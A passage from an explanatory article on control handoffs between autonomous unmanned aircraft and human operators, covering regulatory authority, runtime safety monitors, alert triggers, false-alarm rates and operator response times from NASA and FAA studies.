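# Control handoff between autonomous unmanned aircraft and human operators

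## What a control handoff is and who holds authority

A control handoff is a transfer of authority over some or all of a flight between an unmanned aircraft's software and a person on the ground. It can go in either direction, or between two people, as when someone supervising several drones passes a faulty one to a colleague. Many unmanned aircraft now fly most of a trip on their own software, and a person comes in only when something needs a decision, such as another aircraft on a converging course or a closed landing site. Most of the difficulty is timing, because the aircraft keeps moving while the person reads the message, works out what is happening and answers. The designers therefore have to settle before take-off what the aircraft will do if the answer comes late or never comes.

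### The parts of the system

eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the US federal rules for drones under 55 pounds, treats the aircraft as one part of a "system" that also includes the communication links and control equipment. The onboard automation is the software on the aircraft that can choose and fly a course of action without a human command. The control station is the set of screens and controls on the ground through which a person supervises or flies the aircraft. That person is the operator, whom many rules call the remote pilot. (Aviation law often uses "operator" for the organisation that runs the flights; "operating company" is a clearer term for it.) The command link, by radio or satellite, carries commands up and aircraft status down, and pilots call its failure "lost link". Air traffic control directs aircraft in controlled airspace and normally deals with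 the operator, not the software.

SKYbrary's *Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025), an article in an aviation safety encyclopedia, describes an April 2006 crash in Arizona that shows how trouble in one part of the system can spread to others. The pilot of a Predator B on border patrol switched control from one pilot position to another without following the checklist, and doing so shut the fuel valve and stopped the engine. With the aircraft on battery power, its software shut off equipment including the satellite link and the transponder, the device that reports identity and altitude to controllers. The pilot lost contact with the aircraft, and controllers lost track of it. The route it was programmed to fly if it lost its link did not lead back to the departure airport, and it did not match the one the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had approved. The aircraft crashed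 within 100 yards of a house.

### How much the person does

At one extreme, the operator flies by hand. With slightly more automation, the operator sets waypoints on a map and an autopilot flies between them. At the other extreme, the automation plans and flies the whole trip while the operator watches, perhaps monitoring several aircraft at once, and steps in when something goes wrong.

One aircraft can sit at several points on this scale at once, because designers automate tasks one by one. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from that observation and sorts automated tasks into four categories:

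- Assistive automation helps a pilot who is doing the task.
- Supervised automation does the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to correct it or take over.
- Alternative automation needs no supervision while it runs, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot does the task in the rest.
- Autonomous automation does the task in every condition, and the pilot has no means of doing it.

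The handoff differs for each of these kinds of automation. With supervised automation, the operator should already be watching when trouble starts. An operator using alternative automation may have spent the last hour looking at something else, so the handoff must provide situation awareness as well as control. This means understanding what is going on around the aircraft, what it means for the flight and what is likely to happen next. A fully autonomous task has no handoff, so the FAA's framework requires the automation to behave properly in all possible conditions.

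SKYbrary lists two incompatible meanings of "autonomous". ASTM International, a standards body, uses it for something that has the ability and authority to work out a new course of action when no plan covers the situation. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, reserves it for an unmanned aircraft that allows no pilot intervention. An aircraft that can hand control to a person is autonomous only in the ASTM sense.

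US rules are moving towards having people supervise drones rather than fly them. Under Part 107, the remote pilot in command, who is responsible for the flight, must be able to direct the aircraft. Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025 for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), would use a "flight coordinator" instead. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the coordinator would oversee flights and intervene when safety required it, an operations supervisor would have overall responsibility, and neither would need a pilot certificate. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported industry objections that coordinators would issue high-level commands through automated systems, which effectively rules out traditional piloting. If the final rule keeps this feature, taking control of a Part 108 drone will mean choosing a command such as "hold" or "land", and a handoff that relies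 on a skilled pilot flying manually will not work. The feature may not survive, as Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule was still under federal review, four days before its legal deadline.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

A control handoff separates authority, responsibility and accountability, which people often treat as near-synonyms in everyday speech. Andy Lacher of NASA's Langley Research Center defined the three terms at a July 2025 meeting on m:N operations, in which a number of people (m) jointly supervise a number of aircraft (N). Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) records his definitions. Authority is "the power to give orders and/or make decisions". Responsibility is the duty to carry an assigned task to a successful conclusion. Accountability is "the obligation to answer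 for an action taken by a responsible entity".

Software can hold authority and responsibility. An autopilot has the authority to move the control surfaces and the responsibility for holding an altitude, and the pilot can revoke both by switching it off. But *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues, including Lacher, argues that only a person or an organisation of people can be accountable. It compares automation to contracted maintenance, where an airline that sends an engine out for overhaul is still accountable for whether the work met its approved procedures. By the same reasoning, the company that buys, configures and runs the automation would be accountable for what the automation does in flight. The paper presents this as the logical reading of current rules and leaves open how much accountability should fall on the manufacturer.

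A handoff moves authority and responsibility, while accountability stays with people throughout. The danger is that one can move without the other. For example, if the automation hands over control three seconds before a collision, the operator becomes responsible for the flight on paper but can send no command that would change the outcome. At the 2025 meeting, a panel of aviation regulators was asked how to keep people out of this "moral crumple zone", a position in which someone is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The discussion, as Aptima summarises it, turned to how automation shifts roles and levels of authority, and produced no rule for preventing the problem.

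Air traffic control can also be accountable for keeping aircraft apart. In Lacher's example, the operating company is accountable under visual flight rules, where pilots watch for other traffic and avoid it. Under instrument flight rules, where controllers separate aircraft, the air traffic service is accountable, though the company may still be accountable for failing to carry out an instruction. An unmanned aircraft that turns on its own to avoid traffic under instrument rules therefore leaves a path for which the air traffic service was accountable, and the controller needs to know.

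### Command, control and the loop

Blanks and colleagues want a clearer distinction between control authority and command authority. Control authority is the power to fly the aircraft, held by whoever or whatever is working the controls. Command authority belongs to the pilot in command and includes the power to break rules in an emergency. For small drones, the eCFR allows the remote pilot to deviate from any rule in Part 107 as far as the emergency requires, but the pilot must send the FAA a written report if asked. Under the same rules, that pilot is "the final authority as to the operation", so the pilot's decision stands if it conflicts with the software's output.

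Automation could in principle take over all of the control and none of the command. It is harder to say what happens to command when the pilot does not respond. US rules give the power to deviate in flight to the pilot in command, not to the operating company. Blanks and colleagues ask whether a company could exercise a similar power in advance, by writing contingency actions into procedures that the regulator approves, but they do not answer the question. It matters because the default action, which the automation takes if no valid response arrives by the deadline, is a decision that somebody made before the flight.

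ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (F3758-26, 2026) provides a vocabulary for these arrangements. It was still being balloted in July 2025 and is now in force. According to Aptima, the drafters chose not to define numbered levels of autonomy like those in the car industry's best-known standard. Their terms include command authority, final authority and four positions for an "agent": in, on, over and out of the loop.

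In common usage, an operator in the loop must act or approve before the aircraft does anything. An operator on the loop watches the aircraft act and can intervene, and one out of the loop has no part in the function. The term "over the loop" is less clear. Blanks and colleagues use it for a human who monitors the automation and gives guidance that affects its behaviour, while the automation needs no further permission to act. That overlaps considerably with being on the loop. The useful difference may be that a supervisor over the loop mainly sets goals and limits, and intervenes in individual actions only occasionally.

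The ASTM guide assumes a human pilot in command and was written with one pilot and one aircraft in mind. Following it does not show compliance with any regulation. It does provide a way to check whether an agent's authority is in proportion to its responsibilities, a check that the operator with three seconds left would fail.

### The vocabulary of traffic avoidance

The best measurements of how people respond to a handoff come from research on traffic conflicts. Detect and avoid systems use sensors and software to find other aircraft and advise, or fly, an avoiding manoeuvre. Their alerts count down to the closest point of approach, the moment when two aircraft on their present courses would be nearest to each other. *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, a 2023 NASA simulator study by Smith, Rorie and colleagues, gives the usual values for these alerts.

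| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Well clear | The separation that detect and avoid tries to preserve | 4,000 ft horizontally and 450 ft vertically, with a time element of about 35 seconds |
| Caution alert | Marks directions to avoid and leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the pilot | About 90 seconds before closest approach |
| Resolution advisory | Commands a specific turn, climb or descent, or a combination | About 30 seconds before closest approach |
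| Near mid-air collision | The event that a resolution advisory exists to prevent | Within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically |

Two aircraft meeting head-on at 120 and 160 knots, both speeds from that study, close at 280 knots, or about 473 feet every second. The caution alert comes when they are some seven nautical miles apart and the resolution advisory at a little over two. Because well clear is defined partly by time, a pair on a collision course lose it long before they are within 4,000 feet of each other; at this closing speed, 35 seconds is about 2.7 nautical miles. By the time of a resolution advisory, they have usually lost well clear, and the aim is only to avoid a collision. The software assumes that the pilot complies within five seconds and then turns at 3 degrees a second, or climbs or descends at 1,000 feet a minute. Climbing at that rate for 25 seconds gains about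 417 feet, which is well over the 100-foot threshold but just short of the 450 feet that would restore well clear.

Detect and avoid standards assume that the operator is in the loop for the 90-second caution alert and responds to it manually every time. They allow the aircraft to fly the 30-second resolution advisory automatically, so the operator may be only on the loop, supervising the maneuver.

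### The handoff as a sequence

One part of the same study covered nearly a whole handoff, but with helicopter pilots in a simulated electric air taxi rather than operators on the ground. When a resolution advisory appeared, the automation started the manoeuvre within one second. The pilot could take over at any point by moving the control stick, and could hand the manoeuvre back by pressing a button while the advisory was active. If the pilot did not take over, the automation also returned the aircraft to its original course. Before doing so, it waited for the message that the conflict was clear, then for the coloured bands marking unsafe directions to disappear from the display, then another five seconds. The collision avoidance software logged the timing of every alert and the positions of both aircraft.

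Much the same steps would work for a low battery or a blocked landing site, but a protocol for unmanned aircraft also has to specify what happens when no response arrives. The simulator pilots were always present, whereas a ground operator may be busy or away from the desk, and the command link may have failed.

| State | What happens | What the protocol must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | The automation flies within agreed limits | Which tasks the automation performs, who is in command, and what that person must monitor |
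| Trigger | A stated condition starts the handoff | The measurement, the threshold, and how long the condition must last |
| Request | The automation asks the operator to decide, approve or take control | Who receives the request, what it shows, and the deadline for an answer |
| Answer or silence | The operator accepts, rejects or chooses something else, or no valid answer arrives | Which answers are valid, how the aircraft confirms receipt, and what happens to a late one |
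| Transfer or default action | The operator gains authority, or the automation carries out its default | Which functions change hands, at what instant, and whether the operator can still interrupt the default |
| Return of control | The automation resumes its normal tasks | Who may start the return, what conditions must hold first, and which flight plan applies |
| Record | The system stores what happened | Times, messages, aircraft positions, and who held authority at each moment |

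The deadline in the third row depends on the time budget, which runs from the trigger to the last moment when a safe action can still begin. The fourth row is ambiguous because the aircraft cannot distinguish between a broken link, an absent operator, and an operator who has read the request and is still deciding, unless the protocol provides a way to do so, such as an automatic receipt from the control station and a separate acknowledgment from the operator.

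The fifth row needs the most exact wording, because a vague transfer can leave two parties flying the aircraft, or none. This problem also occurs between human operators. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the 2025 meeting that in some drone operations, going from one operator to two had caused confusion where the roles were less defined.

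## The conditions that trigger a handoff

The trigger for a handoff has to be a condition an engineer can test, such as "more than 20% of messages lost over the last ten seconds." "The automation is in difficulty" is too vague, because nobody could check whether the software had detected it correctly. A good trigger also doesn't fire when nothing is wrong. This is hard to achieve because the events that need a person are rare, so even an accurate detector will produce mostly false requests.

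### What triggers measure

Triggers fall into seven classes. The thresholds in this table are illustrative, and a designer would derive real ones from the aircraft's performance and sensor errors.

| What the trigger measures | Aircraft example | A condition precise enough to test |
|---|---|---|
| A limit crossed now | A delivery drone drifts out of its corridor | More than 50 m from the planned track for 2 seconds |
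| A limit predicted to be crossed | A cargo aircraft converges with a light aircraft | Predicted loss of well clear within 60 seconds, in two of the last four updates |
| A fault | An airspeed sensor ices up | Two airspeed readings differ by more than 10 knots for 3 seconds |
| Low confidence, or conditions outside the design | Fog hides a landing site | Estimated error in the landing position above 2 m |
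| A degrading link | A drone descends behind a hill | More than 20% of messages lost over 10 seconds |
| The operator's own decision | The operator sees a crane beside the landing site | A valid "hold" command arrives from the control station |
| An air traffic control instruction | A controller assigns a new altitude | The operator enters an altitude at least 100 ft from the active plan |

One calculation can serve both present and predicted limits. DAIDALUS, NASA's published reference software for detect and avoid, computes the number of seconds until another aircraft enters a protected volume. Zero means the aircraft is already inside, and infinity means the software finds no conflict within its look-ahead time. A prediction gives the operator time to act, but it depends on an assumption about what happens next. DAIDALUS sets its alert level assuming that neither aircraft will manoeuvre,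 so it can raise an alert about an aircraft that was about to turn away.

The autopilot software described in PX4's *Detect and Avoid* uses a cruder prediction. In one mode, it raises a conflict only when the other aircraft's path passes close enough sideways, the height difference is small enough, and the estimated time to collision is short enough. It estimates that time by dividing the distance between the aircraft by the sum of their speeds, as if they were always meeting head-on. If an aircraft flying at 100 knots catches up from behind with a drone flying at 40 knots, they close at 60 knots, but the formula uses 140, so a 30-second limit is reached about 70 seconds before they would meet. The error is on the safe side, but it causes more alerts that turn out not to matter. The response to the same conflict can also vary, because PX4 lets the user choose between a warning, a return,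 a landing, a hold and ending the flight.

*Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) lists faults including engine failure, link loss and a failed air-data sensor. Its cargo scenario adds external events, including weather beyond the aircraft's limits and a motorway accident that brings rescue helicopters onto the route. Contingency management software can handle many of these by switching to a stored plan, so a person is needed mainly when no stored plan fits.

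Conditions outside the design are the hardest to express as a number because the designers did not foresee all of them. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, analysed flight tests of an autonomous helicopter landing in confined areas. The helicopter could do the task in controlled conditions but not in unanticipated ones, where a pilot would have used judgement. Costello found a way to measure one part of the problem, which is when sensors become too degraded to support a sound decision. He ran 729 simulations with different errors in an infrared sensor and a radar, and fitted equations that predict the resulting position error at 10 and 20 nautical miles. A system could trigger a handoff when the predicted error exceeds what the task tolerates. This trigger would miss cases where the software misinterprets good sensor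 data.

A trigger based on link quality must fire while the link still works, because a takeover request cannot reach the operator over a dead connection. After the link is lost, the aircraft can only carry out its default action.

People initiate the remaining two classes. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* describes helicopter flights in which a NASA test pilot could stop the software from flying an avoidance manoeuvre by pressing a button or moving the flight controls. A ground operator has to send a command instead, and the aircraft must check that it is genuine and recent. A controller's instruction reaches the aircraft only when the operator enters it. The time this takes is part of the handoff, although nothing on board can measure it.

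### How a runtime monitor works

Some flight software is too complex to prove safe by the usual methods. A runtime monitor gets round this by leaving the complex software in charge while a simple, trusted checker watches it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to control research from 1998 and to a 2001 paper that summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". Their subject is the standard that now describes the arrangement for aircraft, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269. It works as follows:

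1. The monitored function flies the aircraft. ASTM calls it the "complex function", and it can be anything that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as a neural-network autopilot.
2. An input manager checks the incoming data. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares independent measurements for consistency.
3. A safety monitor compares the function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both with a trigger threshold.
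4. If either goes past the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, and a switch connects that function to the controls. The switch must have exactly one source of commands at every moment.
5. The recovery function flies something simpler that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as a turn away from a boundary.
6. The monitor may reconnect the complex function once its behaviour is acceptable again.

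F3269 places the trigger threshold inside outer safety limits, the "predefined bounds". If the aircraft leaves those bounds, the monitoring system has failed. The gap between the threshold and the bounds has to be wide enough for the recovery to work.

A drone flying at 20 metres a second straight towards a geofence, a boundary that it must not cross, travels 20 metres before it starts to turn if detection and switching take one second. At a 30-degree bank, it needs about another 71 metres to turn parallel to the fence. The threshold must therefore be at least 91 metres inside the boundary, plus an allowance for position error. A tailwind of 10 metres a second raises the figure to about 165 metres, because the wind carries the drone outwards throughout the turn. A threshold that changes with conditions, which the standard permits, can therefore be better than a fixed one. ASTM warns that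 such thresholds may be imprecise and may need a further safety margin.

After the threshold is crossed, the recovery function may restore normal flight, and the complex function then resumes. It may instead only keep the aircraft within the outer limits, or it may fail altogether. A request to a human is most useful in the second case. For example, if a drone is circling safely because its landing software keeps proposing a bad site, a human has some time to make the decision that the recovery function cannot.

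The arrangement protects the aircraft only where both a monitor and a recovery function work. F3269 writes this as

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

where D_RF is the set of conditions that at least one recovery function can handle, D_M is the set in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_RTA is their overlap. If the monitor works at night but the only recovery is a landing guided by a daylight camera, the protection stops at dusk. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues say that designers must fill such gaps or forbid flight in them.

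A person can occupy either side of the switch. In the standard's ground-collision example, the pilot is the unassured function. A pilot may be disoriented or incapacitated, so the software takes over when impact is imminent and gives control back once the aircraft is clear of terrain. A set of requirements in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) turns the same idea into a compound trigger. The recovery may start only if all of these hold:

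- Predicted impact is eight seconds away or less.
- The avoidance manoeuvre is within the aircraft's limits.
- The pilot has been inactive for at least two seconds.
- All sensor checks pass with a confidence of at least 0.95.
- The database is valid.

An engineer can test every condition on that list, but failing any one of them can block the rescue. For example, a disoriented pilot who keeps pushing the stick the wrong way does not count as inactive. The software also does nothing at a confidence of 0.94, so sensor trouble needs a separate trigger that fires much earlier.

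The human can also be the recovery function that the switch selects. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft with a neural-network controller, where a safety pilot takes over if the controller misbehaves. This arrangement is common in flight testing. In another of their examples, an automatic recovery function acts first and the pilot second. Only the second design looks sound for a remotely supervised aircraft. F3269 requires a recovery function's output to be available when the function is selected, and an operator on the ground cannot meet that requirement when the link is down or the operator is away from the station.

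According to *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), the F3269 standard provides no way to tell the rest of a swarm why a switch occurred. The paper proposes sending health data from the monitor to the other drones so that they can replan. A human supervisor needs to know the cause for much the same reason, since "recovery active" could mean a failed sensor or a strong wind.

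Developers use monitors to call in human operators. In a survey of 34 respondents, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) found that the most common way to handle a violation was to notify a human operator (30%), followed by handing over control (20%). Only 3% reported taking control away from the operator. The most common form of monitoring was a simple check on the values and ranges of variables.

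### Stopping control from flickering

A measurement that hovers around a threshold can switch control back and forth, a fault that ASTM calls "chattering". Suppose a link trigger fires when message loss goes above 20% and clears when it drops below 20%. Successive readings of 19, 21, 18, 22, 19 and 23% would change the trigger's state five times. If the trigger cleared only below 10%, the same readings would change its state once. Engineers call this gap between the firing and clearing thresholds hysteresis.

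A persistence rule filters out brief errors by requiring the condition to last or recur before the trigger fires. Adami and Calhoun (2019), in *TAO Test Vector Evaluation Rev. 1*, tested DAIDALUS near airports with a two-in-four alerting setting, a hysteresis time of five seconds and a persistence time of four seconds.

If errors are independent and each update has a 1% chance of a false reading, false readings will satisfy a two-in-four rule in about 0.06% of sets of four updates. A real conflict that each update detects with 90% probability will still satisfy it 99.6% of the time. In practice, errors are often not independent. A drifting sensor repeats the same false reading every second, so requiring two readings out of four does not filter out the error.

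Waiting also uses up distance. Two aircraft closing at 280 knots, as in the earlier head-on example, cover nearly 1,900 feet in four seconds. F3269 requires designers to account for all such delays, from sensor input to the end of the recovery. Designers usually compromise by making the system enter the safe state quickly and leave it slowly.

Flicker also reduces trust. Rorie and Smith report flights in October 2023 with ACAS Xr, the helicopter version of the FAA's new collision avoidance software. In two encounters it commanded a climb, switched to levelling off after a few seconds, then commanded a climb again. The pilots judged that the aircraft were not yet far enough apart to stop climbing, and said the frequent changes made the system seem unreliable. They did not override it, perhaps because they could see the other aircraft and knew it was a test. A ground operator cannot see the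 other aircraft, and may not know who is flying if a takeover request disappears while they are still reading it. It seems safer to keep a request on the screen until the operator acknowledges it, even if the condition has cleared.

### Why most requests can be false

Suppose that one flight in 1,000 needs a human. A detector catches 99% of those flights and wrongly fires on 1% of the rest. Over 100,000 flights, the results are:

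| | Needs a human | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No request | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 requests are real, or about 9%. The operator sees ten false requests for every real one. In general, if p is the share of flights that need a person, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of the others on which it fires, then

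share of requests that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Even a detector that caught every real case would raise the share of handoff requests that are real only from 9.0% to 9.1%. To make half the requests real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. How often flights need a person matters just as much. If one flight in 100 did, half of the original detector's requests would be real. With safer aircraft, the share of real requests therefore falls, because fewer flights need help.

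F3269 recommends that the designer set an acceptable false-alarm rate in the system's specification. That rate means little unless the designer also states whether it applies to a check, an hour or a flight. For example, a monitor that checks once a second makes 1,800 checks during a 30-minute flight. If the errors are independent, a limit of 1% per flight allows only about one false alarm in 180,000 checks.

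The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on the measure. The detector in the table is right on 99% of flights, but nearly all of those are flights on which it correctly gave no alert. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, ran into this problem with a tool that warns US air traffic controllers of future conflicts. They combined 12 studies and estimated that automation has to be right about 65% of the time before it improves on unaided human performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The tool met that threshold when the researchers counted the times it correctly gave no warning, and fell short when they left those out. They found no reliable cutoff for the share of alerts that are real, which is the figure an operator experiences.

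Designers accept false alarms because a miss can be much worse. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this "fail-safe approach", in which safety-critical systems usually have low thresholds and most of their alarms turn out to be false. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless request, the aircraft should ask for help whenever the chance of real trouble exceeds about 0.1%. But that calculation ignores how a false request can affect the operator's response to the next one.

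### How operators respond to false alarms and misses

Dixon and Wickens ran some of the first experiments on this with simulated unmanned aircraft. They drew on a distinction between two ways an operator can depend on an alarm. Compliance means dropping other work to look when the alarm sounds. Reliance means assuming that all is well and attending to other things while the alarm is silent. False alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance.

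*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested this by tracking the eye movements of 39 student pilots. The pilots flew a simulated aircraft to a series of targets while searching the ground for other objects and watching gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were 60% reliable. One of these imperfect alarms gave three false alarms and one miss, and the other gave three misses and one false alarm. "Busy" in the table means a failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a ground target.

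| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Ground objects found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

When the pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure, and even the unreliable alarms sped up responses. When they were busy, both unreliable alarms were worse than no alarm. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone version took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, against 4.5 seconds with the perfect one. After looking, they took about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group to respond, apparently to check that the failure was real. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked within four seconds when it sounded,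 but they spent more time watching the gauges and found fewer ground objects, although the difference in objects found was only marginally significant.

The two effects overlap somewhat. The false-alarm-prone group watched the gauges about twice as much as the perfect-alarm group, even though its alarm caught nearly every failure. The groups were small, the pilots were students, and the alarms were deliberately poor. Still, at least two-thirds of the alarms in the false-alarm-prone group were real. In the worked example only 9% of requests are real, so an operator would have far more reason to hesitate. A 23-second response would take up most of the 30 seconds between a resolution advisory and closest approach.

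Evidence from driving is more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which drivers ignored warning sounds whether the sounds' reliability was high or low. It also cites simulator studies in which people complied at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms, and one in which false alarms helped because drivers who ignored the system were less affected when it missed something. So a designer cannot apply a response time from one study to another control station.

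*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), a study of 131 people in a multi-aircraft surveillance simulation, notes that supervising several aircraft differs from standard tests of sustained attention. The operator has to keep switching between tasks, with help from automation, instead of watching for one kind of signal. False requests from each aircraft compete for the same operator's attention, and a shared cause such as a network fault can produce many at once.

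### Suppressed alerts near airports

Two levels of alert can reduce the damage from false alarms, because an uncertain prediction triggers an early notice and only an urgent one requires action. Detect-and-avoid systems use both levels en route, issuing a caution alert and then a resolution advisory. ACAS Xr removes the caution alert near airports.

The system alerts pilots less readily near airports because aircraft there routinely fly close together. One on final approach may pass another flying the opposite way on the downwind leg, the part of the circuit parallel to the runway. An alert about it would be a nuisance alert, one that follows the system's rule but doesn't help the pilot. Rorie and Smith describe a terminal area that extends four to five nautical miles from the runway and up to 2,000 feet above it. For traffic there, the system reduces the horizontal well-clear distance from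 4,000 to 1,500 feet, drops the 35-second time element, and issues no caution alerts. It also commands no turns, since a large turn on final approach can disrupt controllers and other traffic. The pilot gets only a resolution advisory to climb, descend or level off.

The same flights show how much the caution alert had helped. With en-route settings at cruise speed, the pilots began to manoeuvre an average of eight seconds after the alert and never needed a resolution advisory. With terminal settings, all five encounters produced a resolution advisory. The aircraft passed an average of about 500 feet apart horizontally, though more than 500 feet apart vertically. Pilots said that the later alert left them no buffer, and that a slight delay or a wrong first move could have brought the aircraft much closer.

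Even NASA test pilots who were on board and expecting a conflict took six seconds to respond in the two terminal encounters they flew by hand, one second longer than the software assumes. Remote pilots in earlier simulations took about twice as long as the flight-test pilots to answer a caution alert, partly because they had to coordinate with controllers and used a mouse and keyboard. At the 500 feet per minute that the flight-test software used for climbs and descents, a ten-second delay means 83 feet less vertical separation, nearly the whole 100-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. The terminal results come from only five encounters over open water, with the airport setting switched on manually, so they can't establish a reliable failure rate, but they make it hard to justify relying on a ground operator for the first response. The aircraft should probably fly the advisory itself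 and let the operator intervene.

Nuisance alerts can also be limited without suppressing the early alert. Adami and Calhoun ran DAIDALUS on simulated airport encounters using the same 1,500-foot distance, but with warnings timed to come much earlier. With perfect position data, the warning came an average of 45 seconds before loss of well clear in the 72 encounters that required one. The system also alerted in nine of the 103 encounters in which it should not have. That number rose to 11 with position data of the quality that aircraft broadcast about themselves, and to 73 with active surveillance, which locates other aircraft by interrogating their transponders. With active surveillance, the system also missed 17 of the 72 encounters that required a warning.

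Adjusting the threshold could not fix a sensor that produces both false alarms and missed detections, since reducing one would increase the other. With good position data, however, an early warning near an airport seems acceptable. If a system removes that warning, the edge of the terminal area could serve as a trigger. The aircraft would prompt the operator to confirm readiness before it crossed the edge, and would hold outside if the operator did not respond.

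## How much time the operator has

An operator's answer is useful only within the time budget, the period after a trigger fires when a safe action can still begin. A drone with plenty of battery hovering over a blocked landing site may have ten minutes. Two aircraft on a collision course have about a minute. NASA has run a series of simulations to find out how remote pilots use that minute.

### Adding up the delays

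Several things have to happen in that time, mostly one after another:

1. Sensing: the aircraft's software detects the condition and confirms that it has lasted long enough to count.
2. Downlink: the command link carries the alert to the control station.
3. Noticing: the operator looks up from other work.
4. Understanding: the operator works out where the other aircraft is and where it is heading.
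5. Deciding: the operator chooses a turn, a climb or a descent.
6. Air traffic control: the operator asks the controller for a clearance, which is permission to leave the assigned route or altitude.
7. Entry: the operator types or clicks the command into the control station.
8. Uplink: the command link carries it to the aircraft.
9. Manoeuvre: the aircraft turns, climbs or descends far enough to remove the conflict.

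The time margin, M, is what remains of the time budget, B, after these delays:

M = B − (t_sense + t_down + t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_ATC + t_enter + t_up + t_manoeuvre)

If M is negative, the operator's command takes effect too late. The sum should include the manoeuvre's duration only when the manoeuvre has to finish within the available time.

Researchers rarely time all of these steps separately. NASA usually measures a single time, from when the alert appears to when the pilot sends the first command to the aircraft. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) describes an earlier computer model that divides a remote pilot's delay into four parts: an initial delay, the conversation with air traffic control, carrying out the decision, and later updates.

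The radio link can be a small part of the total delay. AURA Network Systems' *Unmanned Aircraft Systems' Use of Command and Control (C2) Link Relay* reports tests of a ground-based radio link to a drone in North Dakota. A voice signal took an average of 152 milliseconds to reach the drone and 170 to come back, with estimated 99th percentiles of 175 and 193. The industry standard for such links, DO-377B, allows an average of 198 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 238. A link through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up, adds about a quarter of a second of signal travel time each way. Delays of several seconds must have other causes, such as the system resending lost messages.

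The same link can also slow the conversation with the controller. In AURA's arrangement, the operator's voice travels up the command link to the drone, which rebroadcasts it on an ordinary aviation radio, and the controller's reply returns the same way. In a test of similar-sounding words sent from the controller's position to the operator's, listeners with pilot certificates correctly identified only 68%. They scored 83% on whole messages. Asking a controller to repeat an instruction takes far longer than the third of a second the signal spends in transit.

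### The 2019 ACAS Xu simulation

The most useful measurements come from a NASA simulation of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the FAA's new collision avoidance software. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019) SC-228 WG 1.3 Results Outbrief* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Sixteen active-duty drone pilots each flew four trips of about 45 minutes in a simulated MQ-9, a large military drone, through airspace modelled on northern California. Retired controllers handled the radio, and other pilots flew the background traffic. The drone pilots also had to answer chat messages and deal with simulated equipment failures.

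In *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting for the Airborne Collision Avoidance*, by Smith, Rorie and colleagues, pilots trained for about 90 minutes and controlled the aircraft with a mouse and keyboard. They were to speak to the controller before manoeuvring if they received a caution alert, but to manoeuvre at once and tell the controller afterwards if they received a resolution advisory.

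Each trip included six planned conflicts, four of which were meant to begin with a caution alert. The other two went straight to a resolution advisory, because the other aircraft climbed or descended into the drone's path at the last moment or appeared suddenly on radar. Some of the other aircraft broadcast their positions, which the drone could receive from 20 nautical miles away. The drone could detect the rest only by radar, which reached 6.7 nautical miles.

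| | Aircraft broadcasting its position | Aircraft visible only to radar |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response to a caution alert | 17.8 s | 12.8 s |
| Lost well clear when the conflict began with a caution alert | 5% | 35% |
| Lost well clear when it began with a resolution advisory | 6% | 39% |

Pilots took an average of about 17 seconds overall to respond to a caution alert. Stroeve and colleagues note that this includes the time spent talking to air traffic control. A 2016 NASA simulation with the DAIDALUS software had produced almost the same figure. Showing traffic on the pilot's main map rather than on a separate screen made little difference, although 88% of the pilots preferred the single map.

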